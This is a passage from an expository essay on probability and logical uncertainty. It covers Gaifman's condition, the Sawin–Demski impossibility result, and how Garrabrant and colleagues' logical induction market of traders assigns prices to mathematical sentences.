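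This is a serious gap, because being right about theorems in the limit is easy. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out, a reasoner can achieve this by giving every sentence probability 0 and switching to 1 when it finds a proof. Recognising a pattern well before the proofs arrive is hard, but logical inductors provably do so for a large class of patterns.

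Appel tried to add this kind of learning while keeping the update on announcements. In Eisenstat's prior, the truth-table check is the only rule that a list must obey. In Appel's version, the rules are themselves uncertain. A rule is a program that reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a set time. One rule might reject any list that contradicts the output of some other trusted program. In each round, the process does the following:

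1. It draws a rule at random and adds it to a pool if the rule accepts the whole list so far.
2. It draws a sentence φ and asks every rule in the pool about the list extended by φ and the list extended by "not φ".
3. It discards any rule that runs out of time or rejects both extensions.
4. It adds φ or "not φ" to the list, with odds given by the total weight of the rules that accept only the one or only the other, and discards the rules on the losing side.

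If the reasoner conditions on real theorems, a rule that the theorems always obey stays in the pool, and a rule that gets a theorem wrong drops out. The true rules should therefore increasingly dominate her predictions. In this version, she can learn to trust a program she can't check as it keeps being right about things she can check.

Appel labelled these advantages "handwaving" and soon found a problem. Suppose a rule forbids a list from containing φ together with some sentences and a statement that they jointly imply "not φ". The list may reach a point where this rule forbids φ and another part of the same rule forbids "not φ", and the process then discards the rule. Looking ahead, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that a rule that has held so far will one day lapse, though she should be able to believe that it holds forever. Appel suggested letting the process halt at such points and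 rescaling the probabilities of φ and "not φ" so that they sum to 1 again. A later note states that the result can still be approximated in a known time, but leaves the proof for later.

### Gaifman's condition

Every prior of this kind, however well it learns, has another limitation, which concerns claims about all numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking more even numbers without finding an exception seems to give good evidence for the conjecture. A natural requirement is that a reasoner who has seen every instance confirmed should be certain of the general claim.

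Haim Gaifman gave this a precise form in 1964. If F is a property of numbers, the condition is

P(every n has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0, 1, …, n all have F).

The general claim implies each batch of instances, so its probability is never above the batch's. Gaifman's equation requires this gap to shrink to zero as the batch grows. Suppose the general claim has probability 0.2. If the probability of the first n instances falls towards 0.2 as n grows, a reasoner who conditions on them becomes certain of the claim in the limit, since 0.2/0.2 = 1. If the probability of the instances falls only to 0.25, her probability for the claim never exceeds 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, however many instances she sees. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) proves that the instances make her certain in the limit exactly when the claim has positive probability and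 satisfies Gaifman's equation.

"PA is consistent" is a claim of this type, since it amounts to "for every n, n does not encode a proof in PA that 0 = 1". A program can check any given n, so if PA is consistent, each instance is a theorem. A coherent reasoner then gives every finite conjunction of instances probability 1, and Gaifman's condition requires her to give "PA is consistent" probability 1, although PA doesn't prove it.

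Eisenstat's reasoner can't do this. If A is "PA is consistent" and has the weights above, her probability for A will never exceed 0.996, even if she hears every instance confirmed. Her caution has some basis in logic. The axioms of PA allow worlds with extra "numbers" that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of those worlds, one of the extra numbers "encodes" a proof that 0 = 1, so the general claim is false even though every instance that anyone could check is true.

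Most people who talk about whole numbers mean just 0, 1, 2 and so on, and don't want to assign probability to worlds with extra numbers. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that Gaifman's condition follows automatically if every world contains only objects that have names in the language. They find this assumption natural when a claim is about a sequence of observations. "All swans are white" then means that the first swan is white, the second swan is white, and so on.

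### The price of Gaifman's condition

Gaifman's condition is a problem because it implies so much. Mercier and colleagues prove that a prior that is coherent relative to PA and satisfies the condition for all claims gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The proof starts with simple sentences and works up to complicated ones.

PA proves every true claim of the form "some n has F", where a program can check F, so each of these true claims has probability 1. If such a claim is false, PA refutes each instance, and Gaifman's condition gives the claim probability 0. Universal claims like the consistency of PA are negations of such claims, so they also get the correct probability, 0 or 1. A true claim of the form "for some x, every y is such that…" has a true instance, which already has probability 1, so the claim does too. If a claim of this form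 is false, all its instances have probability 0, and so does the claim. Repeating this argument covers every sentence of arithmetic.

So all reasoners who satisfy the condition agree about arithmetic, whatever their starting points, because they know every arithmetical truth from the start. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true arithmetical sentences, so no formula of arithmetic defines such a prior, and no program can approximate it, even with unlimited time. A reasoner can describe the prior but has no procedure for finding out which actions are best under it.

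Hutter and colleagues accept this. They work in higher-order logic, in which one can also talk about properties and functions, and look for a prior that can learn universal claims. They also want it to be open-minded, meaning that it doesn't rule out what might be true. They show that the strongest version of open-mindedness, which gives positive probability to every sentence that holds in at least one world, conflicts with Gaifman's condition. For example, "PA is inconsistent" holds in some worlds that fit the axioms of PA, the ones with extra numbers, but Gaifman's condition gives it probability 0. They therefore require positive probability only for sentences that hold in a world whose objects can be told apart by names in the language. Priors that meet both this requirement and Gaifman's condition exist, and they are exactly the ones that can learn every universal claim that holds in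 such a world. But Garrabrant and colleagues report, citing Will Sawin and Demski, that the prior Hutter's group proposed has no computable approximation.

Someone who treats arithmetic as fixed background and only wants to learn about the physical world might not mind. Gaifman and Marc Snir took this position in 1982, and required the prior to be definable by a formula of arithmetic only for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues reply that arithmetic was added to the language to give probabilities to richer sentences, which the restriction leaves out. The defence also doesn't help a reasoner who is uncertain about arithmetic itself.

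### The result of Sawin and Demski

A compromise would be to keep the condition only for universal claims whose instances a program can check, such as Goldbach's conjecture and the consistency of PA. Sawin and Demski studied this at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in July 2013. They showed that a reasoner whose beliefs converge on all true claims of this sort must, given some mild coherence requirements, give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences of the next kind up. Sentences of that kind have the form "for every x there is a y such that…", where a program can check the last part. "There are infinitely many twin primes" has this form, since it says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. MIRI released Sawin and Demski's write-up in December 2014 (*New report*, 2014).

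A sentence that refers to itself, like the program Contrary in the argument about separators, shows why something has to go wrong. Suppose that a program produces better and better estimates of the reasoner's limit beliefs, and let K be the sentence:

For any positive margin and any time, the program's estimate for K is below that margin at some later time.

Suppose first that K is false. Then from some time on, the estimate for K stays at or above some positive number, say 0.05, so the limit belief in K is at least 0.05. The claim that the estimate never falls below 0.05 from that time on is true and universal, and a program can check each instance, so the reasoner gives it probability 1. But this claim implies "not K", so she gives K probability 0, which contradicts the limit belief of at least 0.05.

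So K is true, which means the estimates for K drop below every margin again and again. Since they converge, they converge to 0, and the reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false. PA doesn't refute K, assuming as before that the theorems of PA are true, so the reasoner isn't open-minded either. The only coherence conditions the argument used are that the probabilities of K and "not K" sum to 1 and that a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it.

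Garrabrant and colleagues summarise the result as a conflict between computable approximation, open-mindedness, Gaifman's condition for checkable universal claims, and a very weak form of coherence. They add that if the limit has to be fully coherent, computable approximation and Gaifman's condition are incompatible even without open-mindedness.

K is an artificial sentence, and nothing in the argument shows that the same would happen to the twin prime conjecture, which makes the failure less troubling. Still, a reasoner who has given a sentence probability 0 can't recover by conditioning, and she doesn't know which sentences are affected. Leaving probability 0.4% on the inconsistency of PA forever seems a much milder mistake. Eisenstat's prior and logical inductors both take this approach.

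### What remains without the condition

Mercier and colleagues show that dropping Gaifman's condition makes coherent priors approximable again. Their simplest example goes through a list of all sentences once and accepts each one unless it contradicts PA together with the sentences already accepted, in which case it accepts the negation. Giving accepted sentences probability 1 and all others 0 produces a coherent prior, but a useless one, because conditioning never changes a 0 or a 1. Mixing several of these priors, built from different starting assumptions, produces one that can learn. If a mixture gives two priors weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and they disagree about an undecidable sentence, that sentence gets probability 0.7 or 0.3, depending on which prior accepts it.

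They prove that one can't do better than approximation. For example, no program can approximate a coherent prior by only ever raising its estimates. If such a program existed, one could run it on A and on "not A" until the two estimates summed to nearly 1, and would then know the probability of A to a known accuracy, which no program can deliver for a coherent prior. They consider approximation without a known error practically worthless, since "a miss here is as good as a mile". The limit beliefs of Eisenstat's reasoner have the same defect. She can calculate her beliefs at any finite stage as exactly as she wants, but she can't tell how close they are to their limits.

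In 2026 Mercier and colleagues still considered defining a computable prior that learns logically in a natural way to be an open problem. One of their suggestions is to require only that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B, rather than requiring certainty about all theorems. Eisenstat's prior meets this requirement, since the truth-table check excludes "not B" as soon as nature has announced A and "A implies B". The requirement does not constrain the probability of a B that nobody has yet derived, which is where the choice of weights matters most.

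## Logical induction: a market of traders in place of a prior

Eisenstat's reasoner starts from fixed weights and conditions on each announcement. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, instead requires only that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money at limited risk from the reasoner's whole sequence of beliefs. It uses neither a prior nor conditioning. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that a good reasoner about mathematics might have. They designed their method to have only two of these, computability and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow.

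### Shares, proofs and traders

A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence and will buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A price of 75 cents means she gives the sentence a probability of 75%.

The proofs come from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences each day. Each day's set includes all the sentences from the day before. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database.

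A world is plausible on day n if it assigns true or false to every sentence, obeys the truth tables, and makes everything proved by day n true. On the first day, nearly every assignment that obeys the truth tables is plausible, including some in which 7 × 13 is 92. As proofs accumulate, they rule out the worlds that don't fit the axioms.

A trader is a program that places an order each day. The order specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to write its order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵.

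Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. A trader can sell a share it doesn't own, but it then owes $1 if the sentence is true. The order costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the process has proved 1+1=2 and refuted 1+1≠2, the holding is worth $3 in plausible worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 where it is false, so the trader has gained either 53 cents or $1.53.

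### The criterion

A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world, minus what it owes in that world. Its plausible net worth on day n is the range of these values over the worlds that are plausible on day n. A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, taken over all days, is bounded below but not above. A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence a logical inductor.

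For example, suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The proof appears on day 10. On day 9 the sentence is still false in some plausible world, and in that world the trader has lost $4.50. From day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader has gained 50 cents on each share it has bought. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and grows without limit, so it exploits the market.

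The lower bound excludes strategies that win only by taking ever larger risks, such as doubling the stake after every loss. The upper bound is easier for traders to meet than it may look, because the gains only have to exist in some plausible world, and no proof ever has to confirm them.

Every logical inductor therefore leaves some doubt about every undecidable sentence. Suppose φ is undecidable and its price sinks towards $0. A trader with $1 can spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, never risking more than its dollar. Because PA doesn't refute φ, there is always a plausible world in which φ is true, and in such worlds the trader owns more and more shares worth $1 each. So the price of φ can't sink to $0, and a similar trader that sells keeps it from rising to $1. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*,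 a reader's guide, gives the axiom of choice as an example. The other usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, so an inductor that works from those axioms settles on a price strictly between $0 and $1.

### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

If traders could react to prices in any way they liked, no prices would satisfy the criterion. Let χ be the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents", which uses the same kind of self-reference as the program Contrary. At any price below 50 cents, χ is true and a share pays $1, so a trader should buy. At 50 cents or more, χ is false and a share pays nothing, so a trader should sell. A trader that follows this rule gains at least 50 cents a share whatever price the reasoner sets. With a new copy of χ each day, it would exploit every market.

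Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the size of each order to vary continuously with the prices. Traders can build their orders from prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and a restricted kind of division. A trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, but it can buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and move evenly from buying to selling in between. It does nothing at 50 cents, so the reasoner is safe from this trader if she sets that price. Other traders can make the change steeper, but each has some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

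Logical inductors consequently handle such sentences well. If the nth sentence is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who can read your exact beliefs from a brain scan. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Being confident in the claim makes it false, and doubting it makes it true. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will report.

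### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that calculates prices satisfying the criterion for any deductive process.

The algorithm begins by listing the efficient traders. No program can tell in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so it lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, the pair trades nothing that day. Every pair is therefore an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears on the list at least once. The kth trader starts trading on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day.

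The algorithm then caps the traders' losses. For each trader and each whole number b, it creates a copy with a budget of b dollars. The copy places the same orders as the trader until an order could take its loss past b dollars in some plausible world. Suppose a copy with a $10 budget is down $6 in one plausible world, and the next order would lose another $8 there. The copy halves the order, so that its loss in that world stops at $10, and never trades again. A trader that exploits the market has bounded possible losses, so a copy with a large enough budget never reaches its limit and exploits the market too. The algorithm includes every budget because there is no way to tell in advance which is large enough.

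Next it adds all the copies together, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The copy of the third trader with a budget of $2, for example, trades at 1/32 of its full size. The result is a single large trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. All the copies together can lose at most

the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b = $2.

If one copy exploits the market, its gains are unlimited even after the algorithm scales them down by a fixed weight, and the other copies can lose at most $2 in total. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, which means the reasoner only has to prevent the firm from exploiting the market.

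The firm's order is computable even though there are infinitely many copies. On any given day, budgets above a certain size can't yet limit a trader, so all of that trader's copies with larger budgets place the same order, and the algorithm can add up their weights in one step.

Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can't gain. The firm's order for the day is a known, continuous function of the day's prices, and it involves only finitely many sentences. One rule turns any list of prices for these sentences into a new list. It raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the listed prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and cuts off the result at $0 and $1. If the price of φ is 30 cents and the firm would buy a fifth of a share, for instance, the new price is 50 cents. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees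 that it leaves some list of prices unchanged.

At those prices, for each sentence, the firm either doesn't trade, buys shares at $1, or sells them at $0. A share is always worth between $0 and $1, so the firm gains nothing in any world.

A program may be unable to write these exact prices as fractions, so the algorithm searches through all lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The firm's total gains never exceed $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Since the firm doesn't exploit the market, no efficient trader does.

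The search for prices ignores the proofs. It protects the reasoner in every world, including absurd ones, and proofs affect prices only through the traders' budgets. Suppose that the price of a theorem is stuck at 50 cents, that one trader buys a share every day while another sells one, and that the proof appears on day 100. Before the proof, each trader could lose 50 cents a day, so by then the copies of both with budgets of less than about $50 have stopped trading. After the proof, the buyer can't lose in any plausible world, so its remaining copies can go on forever. The seller's copies drop out one by one as its losses grow. The firm's order shifts towards buying, and the price rises. The price need not jump to $1 on the day of the proof. Arbital describes an inductor as a system downstream of a theorem prover, in which proved statements get a probability of 1, and this is true in the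 limit.

### Convergence and coherence

The criterion doesn't fix the order of the list or the weights, but some properties hold for every logical inductor regardless. For example, the price of each sentence converges. If the price of φ instead fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high.

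This simple trader breaks the rules because it switches abruptly between buying and selling and may take larger and larger risks. It might, for example, buy 10 shares during one low period, 100 during the next, and then 1,000. The trader in the full proof never holds more than one share. It starts to buy when the price drops below 45 cents and holds a full share by 40 cents, and it starts to sell above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60 cents. Each round trip earns it at least 10 cents, and it is never more than 50 cents down. If the price swung forever, this trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any other pair of levels, so the price must settle.

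Limit beliefs are also coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain 5 cents on every share it bought. Similarly, if PA refuted "φ and ψ" and the limit prices were 30 cents for φ, 40 cents for ψ and 65 cents for "φ or ψ", a trader could buy "φ or ψ" for 65 cents and sell the other two for 70 cents. Once the refutation had appeared, the payoffs would cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader could repeat the trade every day for a profit of 5 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the algorithm in Demski's 2012 paper is coherent in the limit too. The main advantage of logical inductors is that their prices become reasonable long before the proofs arrive.

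### Believing theorems before their proofs

If a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction.

"Logical Induction" gives the example of a slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, although PA can't prove this in general. For each particular input n, PA can prove the claim "it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n", because running the program on n proves it. Suppose the run takes 2ⁿ days. By day 50 the reasoner has seen only the first few results, and the fiftieth will take another three trillion years. But the fiftieth claim is easy to write down, and once the inductor has learned the pattern, it prices the nth claim close to $1 by day n.

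If the inductor kept pricing φₙ below 95 cents on day n, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and make at least 5 cents. By holding one share at a time, the trader could repeat this forever without risking more than a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who worked with the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan. Once Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, he had good reason to trust new ones that he couldn't yet prove.

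In the simplified example with four sentences, Eisenstat's reasoner gave the next output a probability of only 0.625 after a million identical outputs. A logical inductor eventually predicts such patterns much better. It may never become certain that the program always prints 0, 1 or 2, because that claim is undecidable in the example.

An inductor also learns relations between sentences that it can't yet settle. For any input of the slow program, exactly one of the claims "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" is true. Their prices on day n therefore approach a sum of $1, even if the inductor can't yet determine which is true.

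### Digits that look random

Many true sentences don't form a sequence that can be listed efficiently. Let the nth sentence be "the digit of pi at position A(n) is a 7", where A is the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that calculating the digit soon becomes infeasible. Some of these sentences can be proved and the rest can be refuted, but nobody knows an efficient way to tell which are which.

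Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom with frequency 10% if, whenever an efficient rule picks infinitely many of its sentences, the share of true sentences among the picks approaches 10%. The rule may use the prices so far, provided its picks vary continuously with them, and it may pick a sentence partially, with a weight between 0 and 1. If the sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents.

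Suppose instead that the price was above 15 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could sell shares on those days and pay out about 10 cents per share on average, because about a tenth of the sentences would turn out to be true. It would have to limit the number of unsettled bets, because each share it sold is a debt of $1 in some plausible world. The 10% figure assumes that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense, which nobody has proved.

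A harder case is a sequence whose sentences come in clusters. The first sentence claims that a very distant digit of pi is even. The next ten make the same claim about a second digit, the next hundred about a third, and so on. Each cluster is much larger than all the earlier ones combined, so most of the sentences so far can be true after one cluster and false after the next. The share of true sentences may never settle. Someone who gives every sentence a probability of 50% will look badly wrong at most times, although she can't do any better. Garrabrant and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by considering only rules that spread out their picks, so that earlier answers arrive before the rule picks many more sentences. If these rules can't be used to predict the digits, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents.

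### Learning without conditioning

A Bayesian gets all her later beliefs by conditioning one prior on what she has learned, whereas a logical inductor searches for prices from scratch each day, as new traders join and some copies of traders run out of budget. Prices can change on a day when nobody proves anything, and a sentence's price can rise again after falling to 0. Early prices may be inconsistent with truth tables. On day 17, for example, "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents while ψ costs 1 cent, and dividing the first price by the second would give φ a probability of 1,200% conditional on ψ.

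The weighted list of traders resembles a Bayesian's weighted hypotheses, but a Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything she might observe, while a trader can specialise. It may bet only on digits of pi, or only buy whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper and sell the other. A trader can therefore contribute what it gets right without covering the rest of mathematics.

Still, logical inductors behave like Bayesians in some ways. A Bayesian's current probability equals the probability she expects, on average, to have later. Similarly, for any efficiently listable sequence of sentences, the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n gets arbitrarily close, as n grows, to the price it then expects that sentence to have on a chosen later day. An inductor thus learns not to expect its prices to drift up or down.

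One can also condition an inductor on a sentence ψ by dividing each day's price for "φ and ψ" by that day's price for ψ, with a cap of $1. The resulting prices form a logical inductor for the axioms plus ψ. One could start with an inductor for pure logic and obtain one for PA this way. However, the division uses each day's new prices rather than one fixed prior.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the universal semimeasure, an idealised predictor of bit sequences that mixes the predictions of all programs and favours short ones, to explain why a fixed prior would not do the same job. Suppose one encoded mathematical sentences as bits and conditioned this predictor on more axioms of PA each day. The joint probability of the axioms so far would shrink to 0, because otherwise a random process could produce a complete and consistent extension of PA with positive probability, which is impossible. Conditional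 probabilities would then be ratios of two vanishing numbers and might not be well behaved. By contrast, a logical inductor's limit beliefs give positive probability to all the axioms of set theory together, if those axioms are consistent.

It is less clear how to interpret an inductor's daily changes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* says that the updating mechanism isn't very transparent and that there may be a more principled account of it.

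### Why a troll can't keep prices swinging

In the earlier example, the troll's theorem "A implies B" ruled out "A and not B", which had a probability of 0.25, and conditioning then lowered A from 0.5 to 1/3. A logical inductor must also eventually lower the price of "A and not B" to 0, but it doesn't have to lower the price of A. It can add the 25 cents to the price of "A and B" and leave A at 50 cents.

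An inductor might still respond to the troll as a Bayesian would for a while. But if the troll kept pushing the price of A down and up again, the trader from the convergence proof would profit from every swing. The proof makes no assumption about the order in which theorems arrive, so it covers any troll that a program can implement, including Demski's. It even covers a troll that chooses its next theorem by looking at past prices, because the troll and the algorithm together still produce a computable sequence of theorems, which is all that a deductive process has to be.

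The algorithm's accounting puts only an extremely weak limit on the number of swings. The firm gains less than $1 in total, and all the other copies together lose at most $2, so one copy's weighted gains stay below $3. If the trader that profits from swings between 40 and 60 cents is kth on the list, a copy of it with a budget of $1 has weight 2^(−k−1). If that copy gains at least 10 cents per round trip, the price can make at most about 60 × 2ᵏ round trips. That is about 63 million if the trader is 20th on the list, and about 8 × 10³¹ if it is 100th.

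Under Eisenstat's prior, the order of the announcements doesn't affect the limits, but convergence alone doesn't ensure this. The proof for logical inductors shows only that each price converges, which leaves open whether a troll could influence the limit for an undecidable sentence.

### Guarantees only in the limit

Provability induction ensures that for any margin, such as 1 cent, there is a day after which the price of φₙ on day n is always within that margin of $1, but it doesn't limit how late that day may be. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing an inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. One could set every price to 0 for the first million days, leave the later prices unchanged, and still satisfy the criterion. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about any particular day. A reasoner who has to act on day 1,000 must rely on the particular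 algorithm and its list of traders.

No general formula for how long to wait can fix this. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. Someone could then test any sentence by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a margin and a day, after the calculated one, on which the price is more than that margin below $1. If the sentence is a theorem, only the search for a proof can succeed. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the other search succeeds. This would decide which sentences are theorems, and no program can do that.

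The algorithm's running time is also a problem. It searches for prices by brute force, and its running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and fractions, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave unspecified. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Allowing only traders that run in, say, n² steps would give a faster inductor that learns fewer patterns. There must be some trade-off between an inductor's running time and how quickly its prices approach their limits, but Garrabrant and colleagues leave its size as an open problem. The algorithm also has no way to prioritize the sentences that matter for a decision.

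## What the list of traders and their weights decide

Anyone who runs the logical induction algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues must order the traders and give each a weight, even though a logical inductor has no fixed probability distribution over sentences to condition on. They must also choose the order in which the search tries lists of prices, because several lists may pass the test on a given day and the search stops at the first that passes. The proofs hold for any of these choices.

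The order and the weights act much like a prior, because they determine how much money each trader starts with. All the budgeted copies of the kth trader together can lose at most 2^(1−k) dollars, so the first trader in effect starts with $1, the second with 50 cents and the third with 25 cents. Traders that bet well can then move prices more because they have more money, and those that bet badly run out.

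Unlike a prior, though, the list doesn't assign a probability to any sentence. To find the probability of Goldbach's conjecture on day 50, one has to run the market for 50 days. The earliest prices can also be very crude. On any day when the firm's order doesn't include a sentence, the algorithm prices both the sentence and its negation at 0. *What are Universal Inductors Again* describes a variant that gives such sentences 50-50 odds instead, so the default price is also a choice.

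### Two lists that differ only in order

Suppose two people run the algorithm with the same traders and the same weight for each place, but one of them has swapped the traders in places 1 and 100. Suppose also that these are the only two traders, and that they trade on the slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, whose nth run finishes on day 2ⁿ. The pattern trader always bets all its money that the next run to finish will print 0, 1 or 2. The sceptic buys such claims below 50 cents and sells them above 50 cents, which keeps the price near 50 cents as long as the sceptic has much more money than the pattern trader.

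If the sceptic is first on the list, it starts with $1, and the pattern trader, which is 100th, starts with 2^(−99) dollars. Each time a run finishes, the pattern trader doubles its money at the sceptic's expense. It needs 99 doublings to reach $1, by which time it has won nearly all of the sceptic's money. The algorithm doesn't let it act before day 100, so its first bet is on the seventh run, which finishes on day 128. Its 99th bet is on the 105th run, which finishes about 10^29 years later. The price of each claim stays near 50 cents until shortly before then, although every claim is a theorem and the pattern trader has been betting on these claims.

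If the pattern trader is first, it has $1 and can trade from day 1, and the sceptic's capital is negligible. The claims then cost nearly $1 from the start. Both people are running logical inductors, and their prices for these claims agree in the limit.

The 100th trader takes longer to catch up when prices are less wrong, because each bet makes less profit. If the first trader held the price at 90 cents, each successful bet would multiply the 100th trader's money by only 1/0.9, and it would need about 650 bets to catch up. At 99 cents it would need about 6,800.

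A good strategy is at less of a disadvantage on a real list than in this example. Garrabrant and colleagues guarantee only that each efficient trader appears at least once, but many programs carry out the same strategy, so a good strategy usually has capital at many positions on the list. The weights can also shrink more slowly, because the proof only needs every trader to have a positive weight and the total possible loss to be finite. If the factor 2^(−k) became 1/(k(k+1)), the 100th trader would start with 1/5,050 of the first trader's capital and could catch up in 13 doublings. But no weighting can treat infinitely many traders equally, so some useful strategies will always start with very little capital.

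If the list orders programs by length, the original weights heavily penalize even short programs. More than a million programs are shorter than 20 bits, so a 20-bit program comes after the millionth place and needs about a million doublings to catch up with the first trader. With a prior that gave each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, it would need only about 20. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their definitions for theoretical clarity, not efficiency, and the gap between these figures shows how much the weights could be improved.

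### Any price on any given day

A particular list of traders and weights at least produces definite prices on day 23. The logical induction criterion alone does not constrain that day's prices, because changing an inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor.

To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that someone alters an inductor's first 1,000 days of prices and that some trader exploits the altered market. One can then build a second trader that exploits the original market. It follows the first trader's rule, but wherever that rule refers to a price from the first 1,000 days, it uses the altered price, which is stored in its program. From day 1,001 the two traders place identical orders at identical prices, so their profits differ by at most a fixed amount. If the first trader's gains are unlimited, the second's are too. But no efficient trader can exploit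 the original market, because it is a logical inductor, so none can exploit the altered one.

A reasoner can therefore start with any prior's opinions and switch to the algorithm's prices later. Her early opinions don't affect her limit beliefs, because the limit depends only on her opinions after the switch.

She could instead let the algorithm continue as if the altered prices were the real history. The result is still a logical inductor, because the firm can gain only a finite amount in the first 1,000 days and gains less than $1 in total afterwards. The limit may change, though, because the traders' later orders and remaining budgets can depend on the early prices.

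### How far limit beliefs can differ

Under every list, the price of each theorem goes to $1 and the price of each refutable sentence goes to $0. The time allowed to traders also doesn't affect which limits are possible. *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors Over Other Complexity Classes* calls the polynomial bound "rather arbitrary" and considers traders that may run for exponential time. It states that keeping only a polynomial-time inductor's prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on gives an exponential-time inductor with the same limit beliefs. Conversely, every exponential-time inductor is also a polynomial-time one, because the exponential-time traders include all the polynomial-time ones.

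For an undecidable sentence, the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1, but how close it can get to either depends on the traders' places in the list. One trader keeps such a sentence's price from sinking to $0 by buying another share each time the price halves. Once the price is below 2^(−m), the trader has m shares that cost less than $1 in total, so in worlds where the sentence is true, the trader is more than m − 1 dollars ahead. If this trader is in place k, its copy with a budget of $1 has weight 2^(−k−1). The copy's weighted gains stay below $3, so m − 1 is less than 6 × 2ᵏ. Ignoring the smoothing that continuity requires, the price therefore can't settle below 2^(−13), or about 1 in 8,000, if the trader is first on the list. If it is tenth, the guaranteed minimum has more than 1,800 zeros after the decimal point. Other traders may guarantee a higher minimum.

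Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a bound with a single constant for all sentences. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program) print the sentence φ. For every logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that, if φ is undecidable, its limit belief is

at least C × 2^(−κ(φ)) and at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

The proof uses traders that each buy up to M shares of any sentence φ that costs less than 2^(−κ(φ))/M. Such a trader spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on each sentence, and so at most $1 in total. If φ isn't refutable, the M shares are worth M dollars in some plausible world. So if the bound failed for every C, traders with larger M would make ever larger gains while risking only a dollar. The constant C depends on the inductor, and therefore on its list of traders, as well as on the choice of universal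 computer. Changing the computer changes every κ(φ) by at most a fixed number of bits, so the bound still holds with a different C.

The bounds leave a wide range of limit beliefs possible. For any coherent probability distribution for PA, any finite set of sentences and any margin of error, some logical inductor over PA has limit beliefs that match the distribution on all of these sentences to within that margin. In other words, the limits of logical inductors are dense in the space of coherent distributions under pointwise convergence.

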